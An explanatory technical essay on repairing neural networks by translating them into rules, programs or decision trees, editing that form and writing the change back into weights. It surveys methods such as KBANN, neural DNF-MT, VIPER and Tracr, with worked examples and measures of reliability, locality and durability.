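# Repairing a neural network by editing a readable form of it and writing the change back to the weights

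## The repair loop: extract, edit, write back

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an optimizer runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody picks the individual values or can tell by looking at them what the network will do. When a trained network misbehaves, for example by penalizing loan applicants from one neighborhood or by responding to a hidden trigger that somebody planted in its training data, there is no line of code to find and correct.

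Most developers repair a network by training it further. Another approach is to translate the network, or part of it, into a readable form such as rules, program code or named concepts. A person or another program edits that form, and a final step turns the change back into weights.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. This makes repair difficult, because a repair has to change the weights and most tools for reading networks describe activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that activations only interact with a network's mechanisms, and that researchers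 have paid little attention to how the weights compute activations.

Large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector passed from layer to layer the "residual stream". Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A change to one layer's output weights therefore reaches every later layer.

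A single neuron usually doesn't stand for one recognizable thing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, along overlapping directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because when one feature activates, the features that overlap with it appear to activate slightly too. A single weight can then affect many features, and changing it disturbs all of them.

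Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix W and trains only an addition to it, giving W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes variants like LoRA, which train few parameters, as the de facto standard for adapting language models in production.

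### Patching a program without its source

If a program's source code is lost, a programmer can still fix a bug by decompiling the binary into approximate source, correcting the faulty line and compiling the result. Elhage and colleagues compared reading a transformer to the decompiling step. Repairing a transformer also requires converting the edited version back into weights.

Write w for the network's weights, D for extraction (the step from weights to readable form), E for the edit, and C for write-back (the step from readable form to weights). The simplest complete repair is full replacement:

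w_new = C(E(D(w)))

The old weights go in the bin. In the analogy, the company ships the recompiled program, including whatever the decompiler garbled.

A more careful programmer compiles twice, once from the edited source and once from the unedited source, compares the two binaries and applies only the differences to the original file. For a network, this is difference write-back:

w_new = w + C(E(D(w))) − C(D(w))

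Let r = w − C(D(w)) be what the round trip loses. Difference write-back produces C(E(D(w))) + r, while full replacement omits r. If extraction and write-back were perfect, r would be zero and both methods would produce the same weights.

A toy loan model computes a score by multiplying each of five inputs by its weight and adding the results. Extraction writes a rule for every weight of size 1 or more and ignores the rest. A reviewer reads the three resulting rules, on income, debt and postcode, and deletes the one on postcode.

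| Input | Original w | C(D(w)) | Full replacement | Difference write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Debt | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Years in current job | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Postcode in a certain area | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone prefix from the same area | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Full replacement removes the credit for years in a job, which nobody wanted to change. It also happens to remove the weight on the phone prefix. Difference write-back keeps both, so an applicant from the area, who used to lose 2.1 points, still loses 0.6 through the phone-prefix weight, which the reviewer never saw. Which method works better depends on what is in r, which by construction is the part nobody has read.

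A problem like the phone prefix is a concern in language models. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing*, a conceptual essay without its own experiments, describes knowledge as spread redundantly over many layers, so that one update rarely removes every way the model can reach the old answer and the result looks more like suppression than deletion.

Fidelity, or how closely the readable form reproduces what the original network does, indicates how large r is in practice. The direct way to measure it is to run the reconstruction in place of the original. Sharkey and colleagues report two such measurements from 2024, both with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. When Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4, its language modeling fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute.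 Makelov and colleagues found that reconstructions reduced the performance of the much smaller GPT-2 by 10% when they trained the autoencoder on task-specific data, and by 40% when they trained it on the full range of text. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error linearly from the original activations, which suggests that the dictionaries leave out something systematic. Full replacement with losses this large would badly degrade a large model to fix one fault, so difference write-back is the realistic option for large models, even though it leaves the unread remainder in place.

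The subtraction only works, though, if the compiled weights line up with the original ones, number by number. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) scores repairs by behavior rather than weight values because a network can compute the same function with its units in a different order. *WeightCode* (2026) concludes that an edit W₁ − W₀ computed on one network need not apply to another trained independently, and proposes rerunning the procedure that produced the edit instead of copying its numbers. If C trains a fresh network each time, the difference between C(E(D(w))) and C(D(w)) may mostly reflect differences between the two training runs. The toy model also makes the method look better because its contributions simply add, whereas in a deep network the new part and the retained r pass through later nonlinear layers together and can interact.

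### Three ways to get back to weights

Exact compilation constructs the weights by rule, so that the network computes precisely what the readable form specifies, as Tracr does when it compiles small programs into transformer weights. This step adds no error beyond numerical rounding, but it requires a complete and precise specification and reproduces any mistakes in it. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested something close to this by having OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra write network weights by calculation, with no training or fitting. On construction tasks, the model passed all 85 instances in which the supplied weights and specification determined the answer, and 19 of the 41 in which the grade depended on real data it had not received.

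A computed weight update changes particular matrices and leaves most of the network in place, typically by solving for a small change that sends a chosen activation to a chosen output. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, builds such updates from four closed-form operators, using statistics from forward runs of the network. An update can be exact for one layer on the measured activations and still miss its target after later layers have processed that layer's output. It also shifts inputs whose activations overlap with the edited ones.

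The remaining route is to train the network to imitate the edited readable form. The edited form supplies the desired outputs, and gradient descent adjusts the network to match them. This works for anything that can produce outputs, even if it would be awkward to compile. But a match on the training inputs guarantees little about other inputs, and the optimizer may not achieve a match even on the training inputs. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani sensibly distinguish fitting from calculation by counting a procedure as fitting if it chooses its answer by reducing an error measured on a network's outputs.

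Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, gives some idea of how much performance can be lost in write-back. Lehmann showed language models the source code of 20 unpublished families of games and had them write either Python programs or the weights of a fixed recurrent network with 57,000 parameters. The programs of the four strongest models solved 97–100% of episodes on held-out levels, while the best model's networks solved 56%. Both started from the same known rules, so most of that gap presumably comes from the difficulty of getting the rules into that particular architecture. Learning the weights from the levels shown to the models reached 11% at most. This is a somewhat unfair test of imitation, because a readable rule can label any number of new examples and this training used only those levels.

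### A lasting change versus steering

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In its basic form it adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activation h at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The effect lasts only while extra code adds the vector at run time, so anyone who copies only the weights gets the unrepaired model. A write-back repair changes the weights themselves, so copies include it and no extra code is needed at run time.

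The two are mathematically related, as Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) work out in *First-Order Steering*. Take a weight change, scale it by s, and expand its effect on the activation for input x:

h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s (x, 0)

The second term looks like a steering vector, except that it depends on x. Kunda and colleagues average it over a sample of inputs to get one fixed vector. Steering with this vector therefore approximates a weight change by dropping terms that grow with the square of s and averaging out the dependence on the input. A successful steering experiment is decent evidence that a direction matters to a behavior, but weaker evidence about what a weight edit will do, because the edit can act differently on different inputs.

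### Reliability, locality and durability

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani define an edit by a set U of inputs and a target behavior. The new network should show the target behavior on U and match the old network on every other input. Two of the tests a repair must pass follow directly from this definition.

Reliability is whether the repair works on inputs in U that nobody used to design it, measured as the success rate on those held-out inputs. When researchers have planted the fault themselves and know how well the undamaged network scored, they can report recovery, the share of the lost score that the repair restores, as Faro and colleagues do. For example, a classifier that fell from 71% to 12% because of a fault and rose to 49% after a repair has regained 37 of the 59 lost points, or 63%.

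Papers on knowledge editing (changing single facts in a language model) use "reliability" differently. In *ROSE* (2026), for example, it means success on the exact cases edited, while "generality" means success on rephrased versions, which is closer to what "reliability" means here. Reported scores on the exact cases can also be badly inflated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly, then let the edited models answer freely. The edited models averaged 38.5%, compared with the roughly 96% usually reported in the literature. Much of the difference arose because the usual tests feed the model the correct answer token by token and cut off its output at the correct length.

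Locality is whether behavior outside the target stays the same. Researchers usually run a set of unrelated prompts before and after the repair and count how many predictions stay the same. Some also compare the full output probabilities or rerun general benchmarks in mathematics and translation. These tests don't cover every input outside U, so a good locality score applies only to the inputs tested.

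The definition leaves out durability, which is whether the repair survives later training. Testing for it means repairing the model, fine-tuning it on something else and testing it again. Cheng and colleagues also keep a fine-tuned model that they never edited and an edited model that they never fine-tuned, to separate the effects of editing and fine-tuning. Their edit flip ratio is the share of initially successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. Lehmann's written networks lost most of their success in the first update of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which suggests that durability deserves its own test.

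### Why ordinary retraining is the rival

Retraining skips extraction, so it avoids any loss of information in that step, and it can fix behavior that nobody understands. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), which advocates direct repair, calls retraining "natural and often effective" and objects mainly that it can be difficult and expensive.

Much of fine-tuning's weakness as a baseline in earlier model-editing research came from how researchers ran it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that earlier work trained on each correction until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next. With 1,000 corrections split into five batches, success on the first batch had fallen to 51% by the time training on the fifth ended. Cycling through all the corrections repeatedly, as ordinary training does, raised success to 97% or more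 on every batch. With a better choice of which weights to train, this method beat the best specialized editors by 33.72% on average in editing success.

Its weakness is locality. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, ran the same method on 3,000 counterfactual edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. It scored 99.77% on the edited prompts, 55.83% on rephrasings and 1.87% on locality. They trace the low locality to the training objective, which rewards raising the probability of the new answer but doesn't limit changes to the probabilities of other answers. Their own objective stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough, and penalizes other changes. With it, locality rose to 44.75%, though success on rephrasings fell to 47.37%. This is still fine-tuning, with no readable form involved, and it is the sort of baseline that a repair through rules, code or features has to beat.

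## Logical rules translated into a network and back

A logical rule such as "if B and C, then A" can be translated directly into a network, because a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can compute "and", "or" and "not". In the early 1990s Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, used this to turn rules into weights and then back into rules. They wanted to correct unreliable rules by training the network, which is almost the reverse of repairing a network by editing rules.

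### Rules as starting weights

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a procedure called KBANN that turns each condition of a rule into a weighted link and each conclusion into a unit. The unit's output is

a = 1 / (1 + e^−(Σ wᵢxᵢ − θ))

where θ is the threshold. The output is near 1 when the weighted sum is well above θ and near 0 when it is well below.

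For a rule with P positive conditions, KBANN gives each positive condition the weight ω and each negated condition −ω, and sets the unit's threshold θ to (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. The rule "A if B, C, D and not E" therefore gets weights of 4, 4, 4 and −4 and a threshold of 10. When B, C and D are true and E is false, the weighted sum is 12 and the output is 0.88. If D becomes false or E becomes true, the sum falls to 8 and the output to 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and connects these units to an "or" unit with threshold ω/2, so that one active unit is enough to activate it.

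Until training starts, the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN also adds links with weights close to zero, some from inputs that the rules don't mention, so that the network can learn conditions the expert left out. Training on labeled examples then adjusts the whole network using backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error.

The main tests came from molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters, and 14 rules based on the biological literature. The rules required exact matches and classified none of the sequences as promoters, so they were right half the time, no better than guessing.

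### What extraction cost, and what training did to the rules

Training replaces the regular starting weights with arbitrary ones. Towell and Shavlik wrote a method called MofN to get rules back out of the trained network. It looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". It groups the links into a unit by similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average weight, deletes groups that don't affect the unit's decision, and retrains only the thresholds.

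*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, gives a small example of a unit with three heavy links (weights of about 6.1), four light links (about 1.1) and a threshold of 10.9. Any two heavy links add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold, but one heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5. The light links therefore make no difference, and the unit becomes the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z", where A, C and F are the inputs on the heavy links.

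On held-out promoter sequences, Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the extracted rules and the trained networks. On a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a sequence, the rules were slightly more accurate than the networks. Their explanation is that extraction prunes links that had only fitted accidents of the training data.

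The rules were mostly faithful to the network, giving the same answer on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of those in the second task. But where the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. These lower figures presumably rest on few cases, since the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. The disagreement is welcome if the goal is good rules, but it means that someone who wants to repair the network won't find most of its mistakes in the readable form.

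Training changed the original promoter rules a good deal. The trained network did not use the four rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which EITHER, another rule-refinement program, also dropped. The remaining rules came to accept partial matches where they had required exact ones, and some nucleotides now counted against a match.

The names on the extracted rules are accurate only if each unit still stands for the concept it started with. Towell and Shavlik found that these meanings were usually stable. But when the rules lack a term that the task requires, training tends to repurpose an existing unit, and its old name becomes misleading. They offer an optional penalty to discourage this. It adds (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²) to the training error for every weight w that started at w₀. They didn't use it in their reported experiments.

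Writing a wrong rule into the weights can also prevent further training from correcting the network. In an artificial problem where exactly two of six conditions had to hold, Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 deliberately damaged versions of the correct rule. With seven of the versions, the network couldn't learn even its training examples. A network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the possible cases.

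### A network with logical layers

Towell and Shavlik's experiments end with the extracted rules. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) edited rules extracted from their network and put them back into it. They work in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent's policy maps what it observes to what it does. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands". The network has the same structure, with a layer of "and" nodes feeding a layer that has one "or" node for each action.

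Inputs run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each node computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), with β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The node behaves like "and" when δ = 1 and like "or" when δ = −1. The weights determine the bias β, so training never adjusts it directly. The size of δ rises from 0.1 to 1 during training, because a node that starts with the full logical bias may fail to learn any rules.

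A softmax function turns the totals d₁, d₂, … of the "or" nodes into action probabilities, pₖ = e^dₖ / Σ e^dᵢ. Ordinary training would leave many values between true and false, so Baugh and colleagues can add four penalties to the training objective of the PPO algorithm:

- The average of |1 − |f|| over the features f pushes each feature towards −1 or 1. It applies when an encoder, an extra network in front, produces the features from raw observations.
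- The average of |w(6 − |w|)| over the "or" weights is zero only when every weight is −6, 0 or 6. They chose 6 because tanh(6) is about 0.99999, which is practically "true".
- The average of |1 − |c|| does for the outputs c of the "and" nodes what the first penalty does for features.
- A cross-entropy term pulls each action's own true-or-false output towards the probability of that action. If one action has a probability near 1, exactly one output ends up true.

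Pruning after training deletes every connection whose removal leaves the agent's path unchanged. Thresholding then sets weights smaller than a chosen cutoff τ to 0 and all others to 6 or −6, and replaces tanh with a step function that outputs only −1 or 1. A second round of pruning follows.

The rules can now be read directly from the weights. In an "and" node, a weight of 6 stands for a condition, −6 for a negated condition and 0 for an input that the rule doesn't mention. Translating a rule back into a node reverses this mapping and uses the formula to calculate β. Baugh and colleagues prove that both directions preserve the truth value for every true-or-false input, so translating the thresholded network into rules and back loses nothing. All the losses occur earlier, when thresholding rounds the trained weights.

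### One edit, worked by hand

The rule "a and not b" has weights of 6 and −6. The largest weight has size 6 and the sizes add up to 12, so β = 6 − 12 = −6. If somebody adds "and not c", the new input gets a weight of −6, the sizes add up to 18, and β becomes 6 − 18 = −12. The table shows the total before the step function, and a positive total means that the rule applies.

| a | b | c | "a and not b" | "a and not b and not c" |
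|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 | 6 + 6 + 6 − 12 = 6 |
| true | false | true | 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 | 6 + 6 − 6 − 12 = −6 |
| true | true | false | 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 | 6 − 6 + 6 − 12 = −6 |
| false | false | false | −6 + 6 − 6 = −6 | −6 + 6 + 6 − 12 = −6 |
| false | true | true | −6 − 6 − 6 = −18 | −6 − 6 − 6 − 12 = −30 |

Only the second row changes sign, and that is the case the edit was meant to change. The total is 6(1 − 2k), where k is the number of conditions that fail, so it is positive only when k is zero. This holds for a rule of any length, so the edit needs no retraining or search for suitable values.

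### The door experiment

Baugh and colleagues tested such edits in Door Corridor, a small grid world. The agent has to turn right, open and pass through three doors, and step onto a goal cell. It receives a 3 × 3 view of the cells ahead and can turn left or right, move forward, or "toggle", which opens or closes a door directly in front of it. An encoder turns the view into 16 true-or-false features. Of 32 training runs, 26 solved the task, and 25 of those yielded valid rules. All 25 rule programs reached the goal in the minimum of eight actions.

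The researchers then changed what counts as finishing. In one variant the agent must toggle the goal from the cell in front of it, and in the other it must step onto the goal and toggle there. A conventional network trained on the original corridor failed to finish either variant within the step limit. Baugh and colleagues took the rules from one successful run and rewrote them by hand for each variant:

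| Action | Goal toggled from in front | Goal toggled while standing on it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | a₅ and a₈ | a₅ and a₈ and a₁₁ |
| Move forward | a₂ and not a₁ | a₂ |
| Toggle | a₃, or (a₁ and a₁₂ and not a₃) | a₃, or (not a₂ and not a₃ and not a₁₁) |

Each aᵢ is one of the encoder's features. The part in brackets presumably makes the agent toggle the goal. After translation back into weights, both edited networks finished in the fewest possible actions, eight for the first variant and nine for the second, without retraining.

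This is a complete repair loop with exact write-back, but the test was easy. The original network had no fault and needed editing only because the task changed. The corridor's layout is fixed, so the result gives little evidence about reliability on inputs that nobody considered when designing the edit. Baugh and colleagues also compare the edited network only with one that received no retraining, so they leave out the more important comparison with a retrained network.

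### Rounding, chance and long rule lists

The one run that solved Door Corridor without yielding valid rules failed at the thresholding step. Baugh and colleagues give an example of this failure in which the "toggle" node has weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, which give β = 2.05. In one situation its inputs are about −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, so the weighted sum plus β is about −1.3 and toggling is false. Rounding changes all three weights to 6, the inputs to −1, 1 and −1, and β to 12. The total becomes 6, which makes toggling true. Turning right is also true, so the program chooses two actions at once. The error arises because rounding gives the middle input, which had little influence before, the same weight as the others.

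Some tasks need a policy that chooses at random between actions. For these, Baugh and colleagues round only the "and" layer and write the policy in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, with one rule for each pattern of "and" outputs that can occur. Their proof of two-way translation covers only deterministic policies. One obstacle to extending it is that the "or" layer can have too few weights to match freely edited probabilities. For example, one program extracted for the card game Blackjack had 201 probability rules, but the "or" layer behind them has at most 64 inputs and two actions, and so at most 128 weights.

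Extraction also loses more performance here. The Blackjack networks won 42.17% of games, while the ProbLog programs extracted from them won 40.79%. The networks' preferred action differed from a reference strategy in 20.00% of situations, compared with 27.92% for the programs.

Long rule lists are a problem even when they are accurate. In Taxi, a game in which the agent drives a passenger to a hotel, the observation is one of 500 state numbers. Baugh and colleagues couldn't train their network on it directly, so they trained the network to imitate a conventional one. One condition in the program they print is a conjunction of more than a hundred statements of the form "not in state 14". A person can edit this, but would have a hard time knowing what to change. The program is also slow to run. ProbLog hadn't finished a single Taxi episode after 30 minutes, while the network needed about five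 milliseconds per episode.

### Trees and programs that imitate a network

Most policy networks have no logical layers to read. The usual alternative is to train a readable model to copy the network's choices. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which does this with decision trees. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation. VIPER lets the current tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, adds these records to the data and fits a new tree.

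VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake could lower the score more. The weight of each state s is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the difference between the network's expected score from that state and its expected score after the worst possible action. On the Atari game Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly. The same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues also repaired a tree, which they had extracted from a network that played a simplified Pong. The tree had 31 nodes and scored perfectly in test games, but a verification program found a weakness: if the ball's starting position is close to the screen's edge, the paddle swings back and forth and can fail to hit it. They added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that case, and the program then proved that the tree never loses. Extraction had introduced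 the fault, which the original network didn't have, so the edit repaired only the tree.

The edited tree then replaced the network. Putting the edit back into a network would require training one to imitate the tree. Bastani and colleagues had little reason to try, because the tree played as well as the network and was much easier to verify.

Harder tasks need larger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through the decisions of such deep trees, even though each decision has an explicit list of reasons. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the network well, the extracted tree performs badly.

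Abhinav Verma and colleagues extract short programs instead of trees. Their first method, PIRL (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning), searches possible programs and scores each by how often it chooses the same action as a neural policy. The search can't find a full match if the network does something no program in the chosen language can express. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) calls this the representation gap, and describes how a second method, PROPEL, reduces it by keeping the neural policy close to what programs can express.

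PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between the two forms. Programs have no gradients, so reinforcement learning can't improve them in small steps. PROPEL therefore makes the improvement in a space that includes neural policies, and then searches for the program that best imitates the result:

hₜ = update(πₜ₋₁), πₜ = the program closest in behavior to hₜ

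Here π is the program and h is the improved policy. Information flows in both directions through training and search, but neither direction is an exact translation. The method also learns a program rather than repairing a network, since nobody edits the program between rounds and the program is the end product. According to *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), the original experiments used two program spaces tailored to the task, both built on PID controllers, which are simple feedback formulas common in engineering.

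### Prolog programs in 2026

The method in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) queries a finished PPO policy for its preferred action in each state and builds an ordered list of rules that reproduces those choices, written in the logic programming language Prolog. An automatic editor then tries changes to the rules and keeps a change only if the whole policy then scores higher in an evaluation.

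On a key-and-door task with 16,944 reachable states, the edited program reached the best possible score in all 15 repetitions. When Garrido-Merchán stopped the network's training early, the program also beat the network in all 15. Editing the readable form can therefore remove the network's mistakes, at least where a computer can evaluate every state exactly.

Prolog rules can refer to objects and relations as well as to fixed positions. In another door-and-key game, nine rules extracted on an 8 × 8 grid scored 0.947 on 6 × 6 grids and 0.988 on 16 × 16 grids. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both sizes.

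The advantage disappears when the input is only a few continuous measurements. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the Prolog rules scored below VIPER's trees in all 15 repetitions. Garrido-Merchán proves that if the rules divide each of d measurements into B steps, the disagreement with the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but a slanted boundary between two actions can require on the order of B^(d−1) rules. With four measurements, halving the disagreement can require eight times as many rules.

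Every edit goes into the Prolog program, which then plays in place of the frozen network. This work doesn't attempt to write the edits back to the network's weights.

### What the two-way translation depended on

Both successful translations between rules and weights needed a network that suited translation from the start. MofN works only on networks that began as rules, and Towell and Shavlik state that randomly configured networks violate its assumptions. Baugh and colleagues had to choose the node formula, penalties and final rounding so that the network could be translated.

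The inputs also had to be true or false. In Door Corridor, an encoder produced these values, but it is an ordinary network that the two-way translation doesn't cover. If the encoder mistakes a wall for a door, a person can write rules that work around the mistake but can't use them to correct the encoder.

Finally, the networks were tiny. The logical layers for Door Corridor connect 16 features to 12 "and" nodes and those nodes to four actions, using 240 weights before pruning. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a language model has about 70,000 times as many weights. Its inputs are continuous, and no layer in the model is designed to hold a rule.

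## Code compiled into weights, and weights read back as code

Rules over a fixed set of true-or-false inputs describe a transformer poorly, because it reads sequences of any length and moves information between positions. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language designed around those operations. Each instruction corresponds to something a transformer layer can do, so the program determines how many layers a transformer needs to run it.

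Values in RASP are sequences with one entry per token. An elementwise instruction computes each entry from the entries at the same position in other sequences, as an MLP layer does. `select` compares every pair of positions and returns a grid of yes-or-no answers, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the positions marked "yes". A `select` followed by an `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head.

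*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built it to produce transformers with known workings for testing interpretability tools, not to repair networks. But compiling is also the most exact way to write an edited program back to weights.

### Three lines of code as attention and MLP weights

Their main example, with some variables renamed, computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

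```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
upto  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share = aggregate(upto, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the program produces these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `share` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr builds a graph of the program's steps and lists every value each step can produce, which requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. It then turns each step into an MLP block or an attention head, assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the matrices. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. This program needs 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `share`.

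The first line becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. In effect, it reads the dimension that is 1 when the token is x and writes a 1 into the dimension for `is_x`.

The other two lines become one attention head. Tracr builds a matrix that gives a score of 1 to each pair of positions that satisfies the condition in `select` and 0 to every other pair. It adds a score of ½ for a marker that opens every sequence, then multiplies all the scores by 100. At the third token, c, the head gives scores of 100 to x, a and c, 50 to the marker and 0 to the last x. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights of almost exactly 1/3 for each of the first three tokens and nearly 0 for the rest. The head averages the `is_x` values of those three tokens, which are 1, 0 and 0, and writes the result, 1/3, into the dimension for `share`.

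### Editing the source and compiling again

A compiled network needs no extraction because its source code already exists. To change the network's behavior, a programmer edits the source and recompiles it. Replacing "x" with "a" in the first line changes only the lookup table, and the output for "x a c x" becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Replacing `<=` with `<` in the original source changes only the attention scores. The first token then has no earlier tokens to select, so the marker receives nearly all the attention, and the output for the same input becomes 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3. In both cases, the source determines the new behavior for every input within the length limit, so nobody has to test whether the edit generalizes.

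Adding a line of code can change more of the network, because a new variable needs its own dimensions and may push later steps into later layers. The old and new matrices may then have different shapes. This doesn't matter for full replacement, but writing back only the difference would first require matching the two networks variable by variable.

Training the network also makes the source an unreliable guide to its weights. To compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection and froze all other weights. The x-counting program still worked in six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the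 compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Someone planning a weight edit from the source would have looked for dimensions that no longer existed.

Tracr covers a small part of what transformers do. Its attention heads either select a position or don't, its programs can't express a probability distribution over the next word, and its models leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step in nearly all real transformers. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way. The compiled models also often contain more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

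Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) removed two of the limits with ALTA, a new language and compiler. ALTA programs can contain loops because all layers of the compiled transformer share the same weights, so each layer runs one round of the loop. ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with lists of rules. A table that checks whether a ten-letter string is in a given word list needs a row for each of the 26¹⁰ possible strings, about 141 trillion, whereas one rule per listed word is enough. But ALTA still has little support for arithmetic on continuous numbers and none for probabilistic outputs. Shaw and colleagues say the networks it can produce occupy a relatively small subspace of all possible weight settings.

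In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen train a transformer under constraints that guarantee it can be converted into a discrete program afterwards. The main constraint, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes it, is that each variable has its own block of the residual stream, as in Tracr, and a switch determines which variable a component reads. Training adjusts a probability distribution over these discrete choices. The approach resembles the logical layers of Baugh and colleagues and has the same drawback for repair, since it produces a new readable network and can't convert an already trained network into readable form.

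### A Breakout network turned back into Python

Compilers like Tracr need a program written in a special language. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write a network's weights without such a program. In a single reply, with no tools and no training, it wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three attempts, compared with 517 in the original experiment. Astra also wrote networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Astra was therefore probably not recalling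 a network from its training data.

The original network looks like a compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so its units switch fully on or off. A network trained on the same game with PPO uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08.

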